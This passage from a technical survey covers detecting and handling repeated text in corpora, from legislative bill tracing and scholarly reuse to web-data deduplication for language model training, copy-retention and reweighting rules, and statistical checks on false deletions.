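Some repetition is still irrelevant to such a study. Many states reintroduce bills almost in full, sometimes automatically, and a match between two versions of one bill gives no information about lobbyists. Standard legal wording is a bigger problem because it appears in otherwise unrelated bills.

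Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, developed a way to separate policy from standard wording so they could find which parts of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 had first appeared in other bills. They defined a policy idea as a grant of legal authority, meaning a provision on what governments, companies or citizens can, must or must not do. This definition excludes headings and preambles, but not every standard clause. A clause that sets up a commission or requires an annual report also grants authority, although it is rarely what a bill is about.

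They started with 28,891 versions of the 11,081 bills introduced in Congress in 2009 and 2010, and split them into sections because each section of a US law is supposed to contain a single proposal. This gave 119,704 distinct sections and about 7.2 billion pairs. They kept only pairs that shared at least five 10-grams, ignoring 10-grams that occurred more than 100 times. The remaining 1.6 million pairs produced about four million alignments.

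Three people sorted a sample of 3,400 alignments into six categories: clear matches of policy, likely matches, different ideas on the same topic, similar ideas on different topics, boilerplate, and junk. They agreed over 90% of the time on whether an alignment contained a shared policy idea. A program trained on these examples to recognise boilerplate by its wording classified 85.6% of alignments correctly.

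Many of the remaining errors were boilerplate that the program had missed. To find more examples of it, the researchers grouped similar alignments from the whole Congress and read the groups that contained at least 50 sections. They also labelled another 2,000 high-scoring alignments by hand. The final procedure kept an alignment if it met three conditions:

1. Its Smith-Waterman score was above 1,046.
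2. It contained "shall", "may", "must" or "is amended".
3. The program didn't classify it as boilerplate.

In the sample, 99.7% of the shared policy ideas contained one of these terms, so the second condition excluded very few of them. But 70% of the other alignments contained one too, so the condition removed little else, and most of the separation depended on the score and the boilerplate program.

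Wilkerson and colleagues had tested an earlier version without the extra training examples. It found 97.3% of the shared ideas, but only 65% of the alignments it accepted were correct, so most of its errors were false matches.

The final procedure matched 312 of the Act's 432 substantive sections to sections of 204 earlier bills, only four of which became law themselves. About a quarter of the 204 bills had Republican sponsors, although every Republican in Congress opposed the Act. A deduplication program that kept the earliest copy of each passage would have removed the matching text from the Act.

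The method worked badly in some areas of law. Congress receives hundreds of bills that suspend import duties, and two of them may differ only in the few characters that give the thickness of a textile fibre. Such a pair scores almost as high as exact copies, even though the two bills cover different products. The researchers left tariffs out of their wider study of Congress, along with public lands, commemorative coins and other subjects with standard bills.

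Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, took a different approach to about 500,000 state bills. They argue that legal wording can't be neatly divided into policy and boilerplate, so they lowered the scores of common wording instead of excluding it:

adjusted score = score × (1 − average similarity to 1,000 random alignments)

The similarity of two alignments is 0 if they have no words in common and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Suppose two alignments both score 400. One has an average similarity of 0.2 to the random sample, so its adjusted score is 320. The other consists of routine legal phrases and has an average similarity of 0.7, so its adjusted score is 120.

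Linder and colleagues' approach needs no hand labelling, but it measures how common the words are, not whether they state a policy. It would take away much of the score of a new rule written entirely in ordinary legal vocabulary and leave a standard clause with unusual words most of its score. The researchers say they can't tell whether their approach is better than a trained program.

### Signals that help, and where they fail

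No feature of a repeated passage can settle whether it should count, but several can narrow down the cases that someone has to read.

Very frequent passages are usually templates or notices, so a high count is a reason for suspicion, but in OpenITI the most frequent passages also included sacred texts. The count also depends on how many copies of each book the collectors included. Belinkov and colleagues searched 7,144 texts representing only 4,322 distinct works. If the extra copies were spread evenly, a phrase quoted in about 15 works would reach the threshold of 25. Frequency limits can also exclude a successful policy. Wilkerson and colleagues ignored 10-grams that occurred more than 100 times, assuming that such common text had little to do with policy, but legislators may also copy a popular provision that often.

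Length helps to identify copying, but it is less useful for deciding whether a copy matters. At 2 points per matching character, a score of 1,046 requires at least 523 matching characters. The Affordable Care Act clause that gives nursing mothers break time for a year has only about 140 characters, so an alignment with a bill that copied only that clause would score at most about 280. In OpenITI, the most common four-word phrase, a blessing on the Prophet, occurred over five million times but was too short for the 20-word rule to detect on its own.

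Repetition within a single source often comes from the website's design. Media Cloud's rule relied on this, but it failed when a newspaper repeated a quotation in several stories. Repetition across sources is better evidence that people chose to pass something on, but it can also come from shared software, which is why thousands of unrelated forums display the same instructions.

Authorship can help distinguish a common phrase from a copied one. Citron and Ginsparg (2014), in *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus*, compared about 757,000 arXiv articles to detect copying. To ignore phrases like "the rest of this article is organized", they treated a 7-gram as common if at least four disjoint sets of authors had used it.

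To apply the rule, they take all the articles that contain the 7-gram, link any two that share an author, and count the separate groups that result. Suppose a phrase occurs in three articles, the first by Ahmed and Brown, the second by Brown and Chen, and the third by Chen and Diaz. The first and third share no author, but the second connects them, so all three count as one use. Another 20 articles by this team would not raise the count. Without this step, a passage that the team had copied once and then reused could pass for a common phrase.

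The rule reduced the number of stored 7-grams by only about 4%. It can miss copying if three unrelated groups take the same sentence from a fourth, but Citron and Ginsparg consider this rare, and such articles usually share other, less common 7-grams.

The rule would work less well for news. If forty newspapers printed an agency story under their own staff's names, the story would have forty separate sets of authors, and the rule would treat every phrase in it as common. It would treat a famous quotation the same way. The rule separates standard wording from copying within a small group, but it doesn't separate boilerplate from legitimate quotation.

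Shared authorship doesn't show whether repetition is legitimate either. On arXiv, text reuse was about 100 times as common between articles with an author in common as between articles with no common author and no citation between them. Much of this reuse is accepted practice, such as including published papers in a doctoral thesis. About 7% of theses, reviews, conference papers and similar works shared at least half their 7-grams with other articles, compared with under 0.6% of the rest. A study of how scientists publish should include these works, but a study of vocabulary should count the shared text once.

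Dates can help separate duplicate editions from later quotations. OpenITI dates each text by its author's death, so Belinkov and colleagues counted a match as reuse only if the two texts' dates were at least 50 years apart. This excluded copies of the same work, which have the same date, and reduced the matching pairs from 76 million to 57 million. It also excluded quotations from contemporaries. In Congress, an earlier date doesn't prove that one bill was the source of another, because legislators sometimes introduce companion bills at the same time, and an early version of a law can influence other bills before it passes.

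### The case for strict removal

In most web text, a repeated passage is far more likely to be boilerplate than a quotation worth keeping. Much of the near-duplicate text that Lee and colleagues found in C4 and Wikipedia was machine-generated, with only the names of places, businesses or products changed. One passage of wedding advice appeared 61,036 times, far more than historical research or language model training requires. Outside the web, block quotations likewise made up a tiny fraction of the overlaps that Citron and Ginsparg found, and boilerplate outnumbered shared policy ideas in the bills.

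Checking each case also takes a lot of work. Wilkerson and colleagues labelled 5,400 alignments by hand for one Congress, but the developers of a web corpus can't do the same for billions of pages. If they wait to check every repeated passage before deleting it, most of the boilerplate will stay in the corpus, where it distorts counts and leads models to memorise text. For a general-purpose training corpus, losing some copies of a quotation usually does little harm, provided that one copy remains with its attribution.

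The same error rate can be unacceptable in a narrower study. Suppose 990 of a corpus's 1,000 repeated passages are boilerplate and the other ten are quotations from speeches. A program that removes the surplus copies of all 1,000 is right 99% of the time, but its ten mistakes would remove nearly all the data for a study of which speeches people quoted.

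## Choosing how many copies to keep, or keeping all and reweighting

After a program groups the copies of a passage, someone has to decide how many to keep. Deduplication usually means keeping one copy per group, but other rules are possible. The table lists the main retention rules.

| Rule | What it assumes | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Keep no copies | The repeated text is worthless wherever it occurs | Menus, cookie notices and other boilerplate |
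| Keep one | Further copies add nothing | Word frequencies and the history of a language |
| Keep a fixed number, such as three | A few copies are useful, and equally so for every passage | Training data whose repeats nobody has examined |
| Keep a number that depends on the passage | Length, frequency or quality shows how useful more copies are | Training data too large to inspect |
| Keep everything and mark the copies | Users will want to count different things | Shared corpora and studies of influence |
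| Keep everything and mask the copies | Copies matter as context but not as evidence | Opinions in replies that quote other people |
| Keep everything and give copies less weight | Each copy deserves a share of the count | Statistics that accept fractions |

Marking records which stretches of text are copies and lets the user decide what to do with them. Masking also makes the program skip the copies when it counts, but a person reading the document still sees them. RedPajama v2, a large web corpus, uses marking. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports that RedPajama's developers released 84 Common Crawl snapshots without removing anything and added labels for exact and near-duplicates. Keeping every copy takes more storage.

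### A number that depends on length and frequency

Wang and colleagues at Tencent published a rule in August 2026 that keeps more copies of a passage if it is short or rare. They had found that such repetitions were more varied, while long or very frequent ones were mostly templates and copied blocks. Their program cuts each document at paragraph breaks, line breaks and sentence ends, and joins any piece shorter than 32 characters to the next. For a piece of L characters that occurs C times, the number of copies to keep is

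T(C, L) = ⌈1 + (g(C) − 1) × α(L)⌉

g(C) = C × (1 − 1/N)^(C − 1)

α(L) = max(0, 1 − L/L₀)

The outer brackets in the first line mean rounding up. The term g(C) depends only on frequency. It is the average number of copies that survive sharded removal, except that the user now chooses N independently of the number of shards. Wang and colleagues set N to 100/3, which makes 1 − 1/N equal to 0.97. The term α(L) lowers the number for longer pieces and reaches zero at L₀, which they set to 512 characters.

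For a 128-character passage with ten copies, g is 10 × 0.97⁹, or 7.60, and α is 1 − 128/512, or 0.75. The formula gives 1 + 6.60 × 0.75 = 5.95, so six copies stay. If the passage had 512 characters or more, α would be zero and only one copy would stay. The table applies the formula to other cases.

| Copies in the corpus | 32 characters | 128 characters | 256 characters | 512 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
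| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 33 | 12 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 100 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The number of copies kept rises until a passage occurs about 33 times, then falls. A 128-character passage that occurs 33 times is left with ten copies, while one that occurs 100 times is left with only four. That does no obvious harm in training data, but in a study of influence it would make the more widely reprinted passage look less popular.

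The final number of copies can be higher than T. The program leaves short runs of surplus text in place. Also, if it reaches the limit partway through a document with several copies, it keeps all of them.

### What the rule gained

To test the rule, Wang and colleagues trained the same 30-billion-parameter model on six versions of FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. Each training run used 295 billion tokens. The scores are averages over eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

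| Version of the corpus | Size in tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No further deduplication | 6.28 trillion | 51.89 |
| MinHash on whole documents | 1.01 trillion | 51.51 |
| MinHash, then one copy of each passage | 800 billion | 52.14 |
| MinHash, then suffix arrays | 937 billion | 52.79 |
| MinHash, then the new rule | 905 billion | 52.90 |
| The new rule alone | – | 52.92 |

These gains are small. The new rule scored about one point higher than the untouched corpus and 0.11 or 0.13 points higher than suffix arrays, a lead that Wang and colleagues call "modest". They give no margins of error. *GneissWeb* reports margins of error of 0.04 to 0.25 points for its own average scores. Its tests and models were different, so the comparison is rough, but a lead of 0.11 could easily be chance.

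The comparison with keeping one copy is more informative, because both versions used the same pieces and duplicate groups and differed only in the number of copies kept. The new rule scored 0.76 points higher on average, but more than half of that gap comes from Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. The new rule scored 28.14 on that test, compared with 24.32 for keeping one copy. Across the other seven tests the average gap is 0.33 points, and keeping one copy did better on two of them.

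Training on the MinHash version, which had lost five-sixths of its text, also gave a higher Natural Questions score than training on the untouched corpus (27.65 against 25.87). This weakens the case that models need some repetition to remember facts.

The experiment also understates the harm from copies because each model trained on less than 5% of the 6.28 trillion tokens in the untouched corpus. If Wang and colleagues drew that text at random, a page with ten copies would appear in it about 0.47 times on average, so a model would seldom train on the same page twice. Penedo and colleagues had illustrated this problem with a simulated corpus of 100 identical snapshots, each with 200 billion tokens. A sample of one billion tokens contained hardly any repeats, but in a sample of a trillion most documents were repeated, many of them several times. A developer who trains on trillions of tokens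 might therefore gain more from deduplication than these scores suggest.

Wang and colleagues also tried the rule on web pages that contain code, where the average score over five tests rose from 37.98 to 41.40. They compared the rule only with removing nothing, so this larger gain doesn't show how many copies to keep.

The low score for MinHash alone agrees with earlier work. In small experiments for *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, MinHash alone did worse than removing exact repeated passages, and using both was no better than removing the passages alone.

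### When one copy of everything makes a corpus worse

In 2021, Lee and colleagues reported "no observed disadvantages" of deduplication and concluded that doing it strictly mattered more than which technique was used. They measured perplexity and copying, in corpora that shrank by at most 19%, and said they hadn't investigated negative consequences. Three years later, Penedo and colleagues found a negative consequence while building FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots.

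They first removed near-duplicates across all the snapshots, working from newest to oldest. This deleted up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots and left four trillion tokens in total. To their surprise, models trained on a sample of the result were hardly better than models trained on data that had not been deduplicated.

They then compared what the process had kept and removed from one 2013 snapshot. It had kept 31 billion tokens and removed 460 billion, which they reduced to 171 billion by removing duplicates within that snapshot alone. The model trained on the removed text did better than the one trained on the kept text. In the samples they read, the kept text had more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted text.

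Suppose, for example, that every snapshot contains the same 100 good pages, which stay online for years, and 100 new junk pages, which vanish before the next crawl. Keeping one copy of every page across 96 snapshots loses no distinct page, but it leaves 100 good pages and 9,600 junk pages. Good pages make up half of each snapshot but only about 1% of the deduplicated corpus.

Penedo and colleagues therefore removed duplicates within each snapshot separately. This left 20 trillion tokens, and models trained on a sample matched those trained on RefinedWeb. Further removal lowered the scores, both when they kept one page per web address, which deleted 71.5% of the tokens, and when they kept one copy of each repeated line, which deleted 77.8%. They suspect that most of the benefit of removing duplicates comes from groups with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing groups with fewer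 than about 100 can do harm.

*DataComp-LM* (2024), which describes another web corpus, also reports that the many duplicates left by sharded removal did not seem to hurt the models trained on it. The paper suggests that only large amounts of duplication may be harmful, or that strict removal across the whole corpus may delete many good documents.

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, separated the effect of training on a document repeatedly from the effect of choosing documents that have many copies. They used four methods to draw 138-billion-token samples from that 3.8-trillion-token corpus, then trained a seven-billion-parameter model on each sample. The scores are averages over 22 tests.

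| How they chose the text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Whole duplicate groups at random, with all their copies | 34.1 |
| One copy per group, then a random sample | 41.7 |
| A random sample of the corpus as it stood | 44.4 |
| One copy of each document that had at least seven | 45.8 |

The first row shows that training on many copies of the same documents is harmful. The random sample in the third row contained few copies because it covered less than 4% of the corpus. But a document with ten copies had ten chances of being sampled, compared with one after deduplication. The higher score in the third row therefore suggests that documents with many copies were already better. The last row supports this, since its sample excluded over 96% of the documents and still scored highest.

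A developer can use the number of copies as a sign of quality without training on the copies. Fang and colleagues ranked each document by its duplicate count and by a quality classifier, and used the worse of the two ranks. Taking one copy of each top-ranked document gave a score of 46.1, while taking four copies of fewer documents gave 44.6. When text was scarce, with only about twice as much available as they needed, it was better to include more documents and repeat the best ones.

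FineWeb's result doesn't hold for every corpus drawn from it. *Primus* (2025), a collection for training cybersecurity models, started with 1.21 billion tokens of relevant text selected from FineWeb. Removing duplicates across snapshots left 0.23 billion. A model trained on the deduplicated text clearly outperformed one trained on an equally large random sample that still contained duplicates, probably because the selection had already excluded most of the junk, so the copies no longer helped maintain the proportion of good pages.

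### Repeating documents on purpose

Some developers reduce every group to one copy, record how many copies it had, and then repeat chosen documents during training. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an open model with 70 billion parameters, describes the aim as making repetition "a design choice, not an accident". For web pages, the developers repeated a document three times if it had 2 to 5 copies, five times if it had 6 to 100, eight times if it had 101 to 1,000, and ten times if it had more.

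Giving the largest groups the highest weight seems strange, because the same developers found that groups with at least 1,000 members usually contained disclaimers, terms and conditions and other templates. Small groups were often successive versions of one page, such as a staff list. The weight hardly mattered, though, because documents with more than 1,000 copies made up less than 0.01% of the training mixture.

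Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, objected to fixed weights because the size of duplicate groups depends on the size of the corpus, which varies greatly across the more than 1,000 languages FineWeb2 covers. After keeping one document per group, they ran their usual quality filters and recorded the share of documents removed at each group size. In French, the filters removed more than average from documents that originally had no copies and from those with the most copies. They removed the smallest share from groups of intermediate size. Most other languages the researchers examined had a similar pattern.

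They turned these removal rates into weights. The group size with the lowest rate got a weight of 10, so those documents appear ten times. Any size with a rate above the overall average got a weight of 1, and the researchers interpolated between these two points. If the interpolation is linear, the formula for the sizes in between is

weight = 1 + 9 × (overall rate − rate for this size) / (overall rate − lowest rate)

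Suppose the filters remove 50% of all documents, 30% of those in groups of the best size, and 40% of those in groups of another size. Documents in the 40% category get a weight of 1 + 9 × 10/20, or 5.5. The researchers trained separate models for nine languages and found that reweighting generally raised scores, even in languages where deduplication alone had brought little or no improvement.

Chudnovsky and colleagues found that exact repeats can waste a third of a model's training computation, but the waste was greatest when a small part of the data appeared over a hundred times. Fang and colleagues tested a milder case in which a 12.6-billion-parameter model read its whole training set several times. With the same total number of tokens, ten passes gave a score of 0.489, compared with 0.550 for one pass over ten times as much text of the same kind. Doubling the weight decay, a setting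 that keeps a model's parameters small, raised the ten-pass score to 0.523. With this change, ten passes over well-filtered text beat one pass over the larger, less selective corpus that the text came from.

### Requiring more than one match before deleting

Another way to lose less text is to require stronger evidence before deleting a document. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do this with a vote in *CuraWeb*, a corpus from the Chinese company Meituan. The vote is the soft part of what they call "soft deduplication", which still deletes documents outright.

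Embedding-based deduplication runs after MinHash, on documents that are similar in meaning but share too few n-grams for MinHash to catch. Many are template pages, such as tax calculators for different places, and others are later crawls of a page that has changed. The method computes an embedding for each document and compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Deleting every document with even one match above a threshold such as 0.95 would be risky, because specialised texts on the same subject share so much vocabulary.

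Each match instead adds points to a document's total, from 2 for a similarity of 0.90 to 8 for a similarity of 0.99 or more. The program deletes the document only if the total exceeds 10. The table shows the false-positive rate, the share of apparent duplicates that weren't redundant.

| Similarity | Points per match | One match is enough | With voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 1.00 | 8 | 37.5% | 28.0% |
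| 0.98 to 0.99 | 7 | 34.8% | 21.9% |
| 0.96 to 0.98 | 6 | 42.2% | 23.1% |
| 0.95 to 0.96 | 5 | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| 0.94 to 0.95 | 4 | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| 0.92 to 0.94 | 3 | 71.6% | 34.5% |
| 0.90 to 0.92 | 2 | 85.0% | 44.4% |

Voting lowered the rate of wrong deletions in every band, but more than a fifth of the deletions were still wrong. If the errors in two matches were independent, requiring both matches would cut a rate of 37.5% to about 14%. The actual rate was 28%, probably because a technical document that resembles one unrelated text in its field tends to resemble several.

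The step reduced the corpus from 7.97 billion documents to 6.42 billion. Even at the lowest false-positive rate in the table, about 340 million of the deleted documents would not have been redundant. Skipping the step still made the trained model worse, so the deletions were worthwhile for Li and colleagues, but they would not be for someone who needs the tax rate in a particular place.

Voting also leaves some real duplicates alone. If two documents match only each other, each gets at most 8 points, so both stay.

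### Weights instead of deletions

The simplest way to keep everything is to give each of the m copies in a duplicate group a weight of 1/m. Together the copies then count as one. For a word that occurs cᵢ times in copy i of a passage with mᵢ copies, the corrected total is

Σ cᵢ / mᵢ

In the earlier example of a 50-word notice on 2,000 pages, the notices contained a term 4,000 times and the rest of the corpus contained it 100 times. Weighting each copy of the notice by 1/2,000 reduces the notices' contribution to 2, for a total of 102. Keeping only one notice would give the same total, but reweighting avoids having to choose which copy to keep and leaves every page complete.

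When only part of a document is copied, the weights should apply to individual passages. Suppose a 600-word forum post includes a 100-word quotation that occurs seven times in the corpus. The post's 500 new words count in full, and this copy of the quotation counts as about 14 words. Weighting the whole post by 1/7 would discount the new writing too.

Mistakes in grouping also do less harm with weighting. If a program wrongly groups two different articles, keeping one copy deletes the other article, while weighting halves the influence of each. Weighting keeps both texts, so the researcher can correct the error later.

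Equal weights don't suit every study. When Ben quotes Ana's message in order to disagree, giving each copy a weight of 1/2 attributes half of Ana's opinion to Ben. A study of opinion needs a weight of 1 for Ana's copy and 0 for Ben's, which amounts to masking. A study of influence needs a weight of 1 for every reprint and 0 for pages the crawler fetched again. Researchers can store several sets of weights for the same corpus and choose the one that fits their question.

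A compromise is to weight each of a text's m copies by 1/√m. Thirty copies of a news story then count as about 5.5 stories, so wide circulation still matters but doesn't dominate.

Some programs accept only whole documents, so they can't give each of m copies a weight of 1/m. Fang and colleagues' sampling code works around this by keeping each copy at random with probability 1/m, or a multiple of that for documents they want to repeat. At 1/m, one copy stays on average, but the number varies, and the chance that none survives is (1 − 1/m)^m, which is 25% for a pair and about 35% for ten copies. This method may be acceptable when sampling a small part of a huge corpus, but it isn't safe for an archive.

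He, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *SoftDedup*, avoid grouping copies altogether. They train a simple model on the corpus that predicts each token from the three before it, and use it to measure how predictable every document is. Text with many copies becomes easy to predict. The weight of a document is

W ∝ (1/p)^T

where p is the geometric mean of the probabilities of its tokens, and T controls how strongly the weights differ. To save work, He and colleagues sort the documents by p, divide them into 20 equal parts and give each part one weight. In their main test, the rarest text had ten times the weight of the most common.

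They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens. The average score over 12 tests was 36.78 without the weights, 37.38 with a MinHash-deduplicated version of the corpus, and 38.55 with the weights. The MinHash version had also lost its short documents, so the comparison isn't purely between weighting duplicates and deleting them.

Predictability is only a rough measure of copying. An original page written in stock phrases gets a low weight, and an incoherent list of keywords may get a high one. A tenfold range is also too narrow for extreme cases, because 60,000 copies of one page would still count as much as 6,000 of the rarest pages. The method works better as an addition to deduplication. On two already deduplicated corpora, models trained with the weights reached the same perplexity in 26% to 39% fewer steps.

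### A topic model that treats copied words as copied

A topic model can also account for copying directly, rather than just giving copied passages different weights. In 2014, Cohen and colleagues introduced such a model, Red-LDA, for patient notes in which staff had pasted old text into new entries. It is a version of LDA that also requires information on which notes belong to the same patient and which words in each note are copies.

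For each patient, the program takes the longest note as the source. It compares fingerprints to find the words in the other notes that match the source, then treats the two kinds of words differently:

1. A new word gets its topic in the usual way, from the note's mixture of topics and the words typical of each topic.
2. A copied word can only get a topic that the same word has in the source note.
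3. Copied words don't count when the program estimates which words are typical of a topic.

An unusual word that staff paste into 50 later notes therefore counts once towards the topic's vocabulary instead of 51 times. The copied words still help identify the topics of the notes that contain them, so a pasted paragraph about breast cancer can show what the new sentence beneath it refers to.

In the 2014 comparison, a version of LDA called Red-LDA predicted 250 notes from other patients better than LDA did with either method of deleting copies. It also ran slightly faster than ordinary LDA (7.35 minutes against 8.3) because it considers fewer topics for a copied word.

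Two medical experts also compared 25 topics from Red-LDA with similar ones from ordinary LDA. They preferred the Red-LDA version in 13 cases and the ordinary version in four, but in those four they disagreed with each other and had little confidence. Topics that had no match received an average rating of 3.1 for Red-LDA and 2.7 for ordinary LDA, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.1). The experts didn't rate topics from the two deletion methods, so the only evidence that Red-LDA is better than deleting text is the prediction test.

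The method suits patient records, and similarly email threads, because the groups are known in advance and most copying happens within them. In a news archive, a program would first have to find the duplicate groups. Using a single source per group also misses some copying. Suppose the longest note, which serves as the source, dates from January. If a doctor adds a paragraph in March and colleagues paste it into every later note, the program treats each copy as new writing.

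## Checking a removal and reporting it

A program that deletes the wrong text usually finishes without an error message, so someone has to check the result, most easily with arithmetic.

### Balancing the word counts

The accounts for a removal need five numbers:

1. The words in the corpus before the removal.
2. The words left after it.
3. The distinct words marked as copied, with each position in a document counted once.
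4. The words in surplus copies.
5. The duplicate groups that no longer have any copy.

The first number minus the second is the number of words deleted, which can't exceed the number of words in surplus copies. The last number should be zero unless the project meant to delete every copy, as it might with cookie notices, in which case every copy counts as surplus.

Suppose a forum archive of 500,000 words contains 400 different passages of 100 words, each repeated in five posts. Together, the copies contain 200,000 words. If one copy of each passage should stay, 160,000 words are surplus.

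| Words to delete, according to the program | Groups left with no copy | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 160,000 | 0 | None, the accounts balance |
| 190,000 | 0 | 30,000 words came from outside the copies, such as replies between quotations |
| 200,000 | 400 | The program deleted every copy |
| 800,000 | – | The program added up all the alignments (5 × 4 × 100 words for each passage) |

The totals can also match by chance. If the program deleted 10,000 words of replies and missed 10,000 words of surplus copies, it would still report 160,000. The rule should therefore hold for each duplicate group and each document as well as for the whole corpus.

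Another quick check is to list every 5-gram that occurs in the deleted text but nowhere in the remaining text. If all the copies were exact, the list should be empty. With near-duplicates, it will include 5-grams that contain changed dates and scanning errors. If the 5-grams on the list cover a whole sentence, the program probably deleted something unique.

Published removal counts can also count the same document more than once. Kocur excluded documents from the Polish corpus under eight criteria, including duplication and signs of a date after 1918. The counts for each criterion add up to 4,148, but only 3,733 documents were excluded, because some met more than one criterion. Subtracting 3,733 from the original 298,102 documents gives the 294,369 in the finished corpus.

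The document counts for the Armenian news corpus also add up. Arakelyan and colleagues report how many documents were left after each stage, ending with 4,308,383 for training. Adding the 60,000 test documents gives 4,368,383, which matches their separate count by news outlet. Their program stops the release if an exact duplicate appears in both the training and test data, or if more than 0.1% of the test documents have a near-duplicate in training.

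### Reading a sample of the deletions

Arithmetic can't show whether two passages were really copies, or whether a copy was a quotation worth keeping. Someone has to read a sample.

The sample should include deletions drawn at random from each band of length and frequency. A single random draw from a web corpus would consist mostly of very common boilerplate and might include hardly any long or rare passages, where a mistake does more harm. The reader needs the text around each deletion, the copy that stayed, and the source and date of both. *VL-Dedup* (2026), which describes a method for collections of captioned images, similarly compares each deleted record with the records kept from its group. It also suggests checking a sample before deleting anything from the whole corpus.

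Reviewers also need a way to record when they are unsure. For *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of programs that detect machine-written Russian, researchers reviewed 113 documents in which more than a tenth of the text was repeated sentences. They traced the repetition to faulty extraction in 75 documents and to a faulty intermediate file in 28, and corrected all 103. They left the other ten unedited, one because the repetition was in the source and nine because they couldn't establish its origin.

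Suppose a reader finds 12 false deletions in a random sample of 200. The estimated rate p is 6%. A 95% interval for a sample of n deletions is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. This gives 3.5% to 10.2%, or roughly 3% to 10%. If the program made a million deletions, somewhere between 35,000 and 102,000 of them were probably false. Halving the width of the interval would take about 800 deletions.

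The interval is too narrow if many of the deletions came from one template, because copies aren't independent evidence. Taking one deletion per duplicate group avoids this, but gives a rate per group instead of per deletion.

If a reader checks a sample of n deletions and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Showing that the rate is probably below 1% therefore takes a sample of 300 deletions with no errors.

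### What small and uneven samples can show

Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, measured false removals in 16 collections of mathematics problems used to train language models. The rules being evaluated removed problems that matched a question in any of six tests. Two reviewers worked without knowing which problems each rule had removed. For 80 problems, they read every possible match, because a problem that resembles one test question by chance may be a real copy of another.

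Five of the rules removed any problem whose embedding was similar enough to a test question's, and any problem whose wording closely matched one. Another rule used a language model to judge doubtful cases one at a time.

| Rule | Removed from the sample of 80 | Confirmed false | Removed from all 1,673,514 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of at least 0.80 | 59 | 52 | 16,067 |
| At least 0.85 | 25 | 19 | 7,701 |
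| At least 0.90 | 7 | 3 | 2,720 |
| At least 0.95 | 5 | 1 | 1,491 |
| At least 0.98 | 4 | 1 | 1,106 |
| Case-by-case judgment | 6 | 0 | 1,314 |

At the loosest threshold, 88% of the sampled removals were false. Reviewers judged that these were different problems, including some that used the same template with new numbers. The error rates in the lower rows are much less certain. One error in five removals is 20%, but the formula gives an interval of about 4% to 62%. Case-by-case judgment had no confirmed errors, but with only six removals, one of them unresolved, the true rate could be nearly 40%.

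Xin also warns against applying the 88% to all 16,067 removals. The sample took five problems from each collection, regardless of its size. When a sample covers bands or sources unevenly, each one's rate needs a weight:

overall rate = Σ (Nₕ / N) × pₕ

where Nₕ is the number of deletions in band h, N is the total, and pₕ is the rate found in that band.

*Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026), a *New York Times* project, shows the effect of the weights. It describes a search system for the files on Jeffrey Epstein that the US Department of Justice released in January 2026. The system compared each of 2.68 million pages with its nearest match, using the text and look of the page, and flagged the page as a duplicate if the similarity was at least 0.92. To check this, the researchers labelled 400 pairs from four similarity bands.

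About 64% of the flagged pairs with a similarity of 0.97 or more were real duplicates, but only 22.5% of those between 0.92 and 0.97 were. The lower band was much larger (547,899 pages against 82,417), so weighting by band size gave a precision of 0.28, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.35. Pooling the sampled pairs without weighting would have given about 0.34.

An example query in the paper excludes flagged pages from a search for new material, but most of those pages would not have been duplicates. Some false matches were versions of the same page with different redactions, so one version may show a name that the other hides. The *Times* could recover those pages by changing the query, but a project that had deleted them could not.

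### Testing for copies the program missed

A sample of deletions contains only text that the program found, so checking it can't show whether the program missed any copies. Reading random pairs from the remaining text could show this, but it is rarely practical. In one newspaper test set, about one pair in 1,800 was a duplicate, so a reader would have to compare 1,800 pairs on average to find one.

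Even a low error rate among unflagged pages can mean many missed copies. Nguyen and colleagues estimated that 1.4% of the unflagged pages in the Epstein files had a duplicate as their nearest match. That is about 29,000 of two million pages, or 14% of all the duplicates in the comparison.

One solution is to plant copies and count how many the program finds. Metales and colleagues edited 200 news articles as a client newspaper might, removing the dateline, agency credit and first line and cutting the last 30%. Their MinHash search linked 92% of the edited copies to the originals. They also had three language models rewrite each article, keeping every name and number, and the search found none of the 600 rewrites. Planted copies test the program only on the kinds of change the researchers thought to make, as do the pairs built to test FindMyText.

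Checking a sample of documents with a more sensitive method also helps, as Kocur did with a containment test on the Polish corpus. The test found 51 test documents with at least 90% of their content in the training data. Many were the same newspaper issues under different library numbers, with a Jaccard similarity of about 0.75, just below the 0.8 threshold. Kocur moved every test document with at least half its content in the training data back to the training side and repeated the search until no such documents were left.

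Agreement with another program is weaker evidence. The 94% to 97% figure for *FOLD* is a share of the duplicates that an established LSH pipeline had found, because comparing every pair would have taken too long. Copies that both programs missed therefore don't lower the figure.

### NEWS-COPY and newer tests

The most thorough way to check a removal is to label every duplicate in a small part of the collection. In 2022, *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* introduced NEWS-COPY, a dataset of 27,210 articles from 973 American newspapers, with 122,876 known duplicate pairs. Newspapers print the same agency story within a few days of one another, so the researchers could find nearly all its copies by searching a narrow range of dates.

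They took every front-page article from two consecutive days in 1930 and one day each in 1955 and 1974, and used a loose 5-gram search to find candidate groups of duplicates. Student assistants removed wrong links, merged groups that belonged together, and checked every article still without a group. On a sample of 8,512 pairs, the annotators agreed 98.1% of the time. The assistants did not exhaustively search the remaining 8,011 articles, which were for training and validating models.

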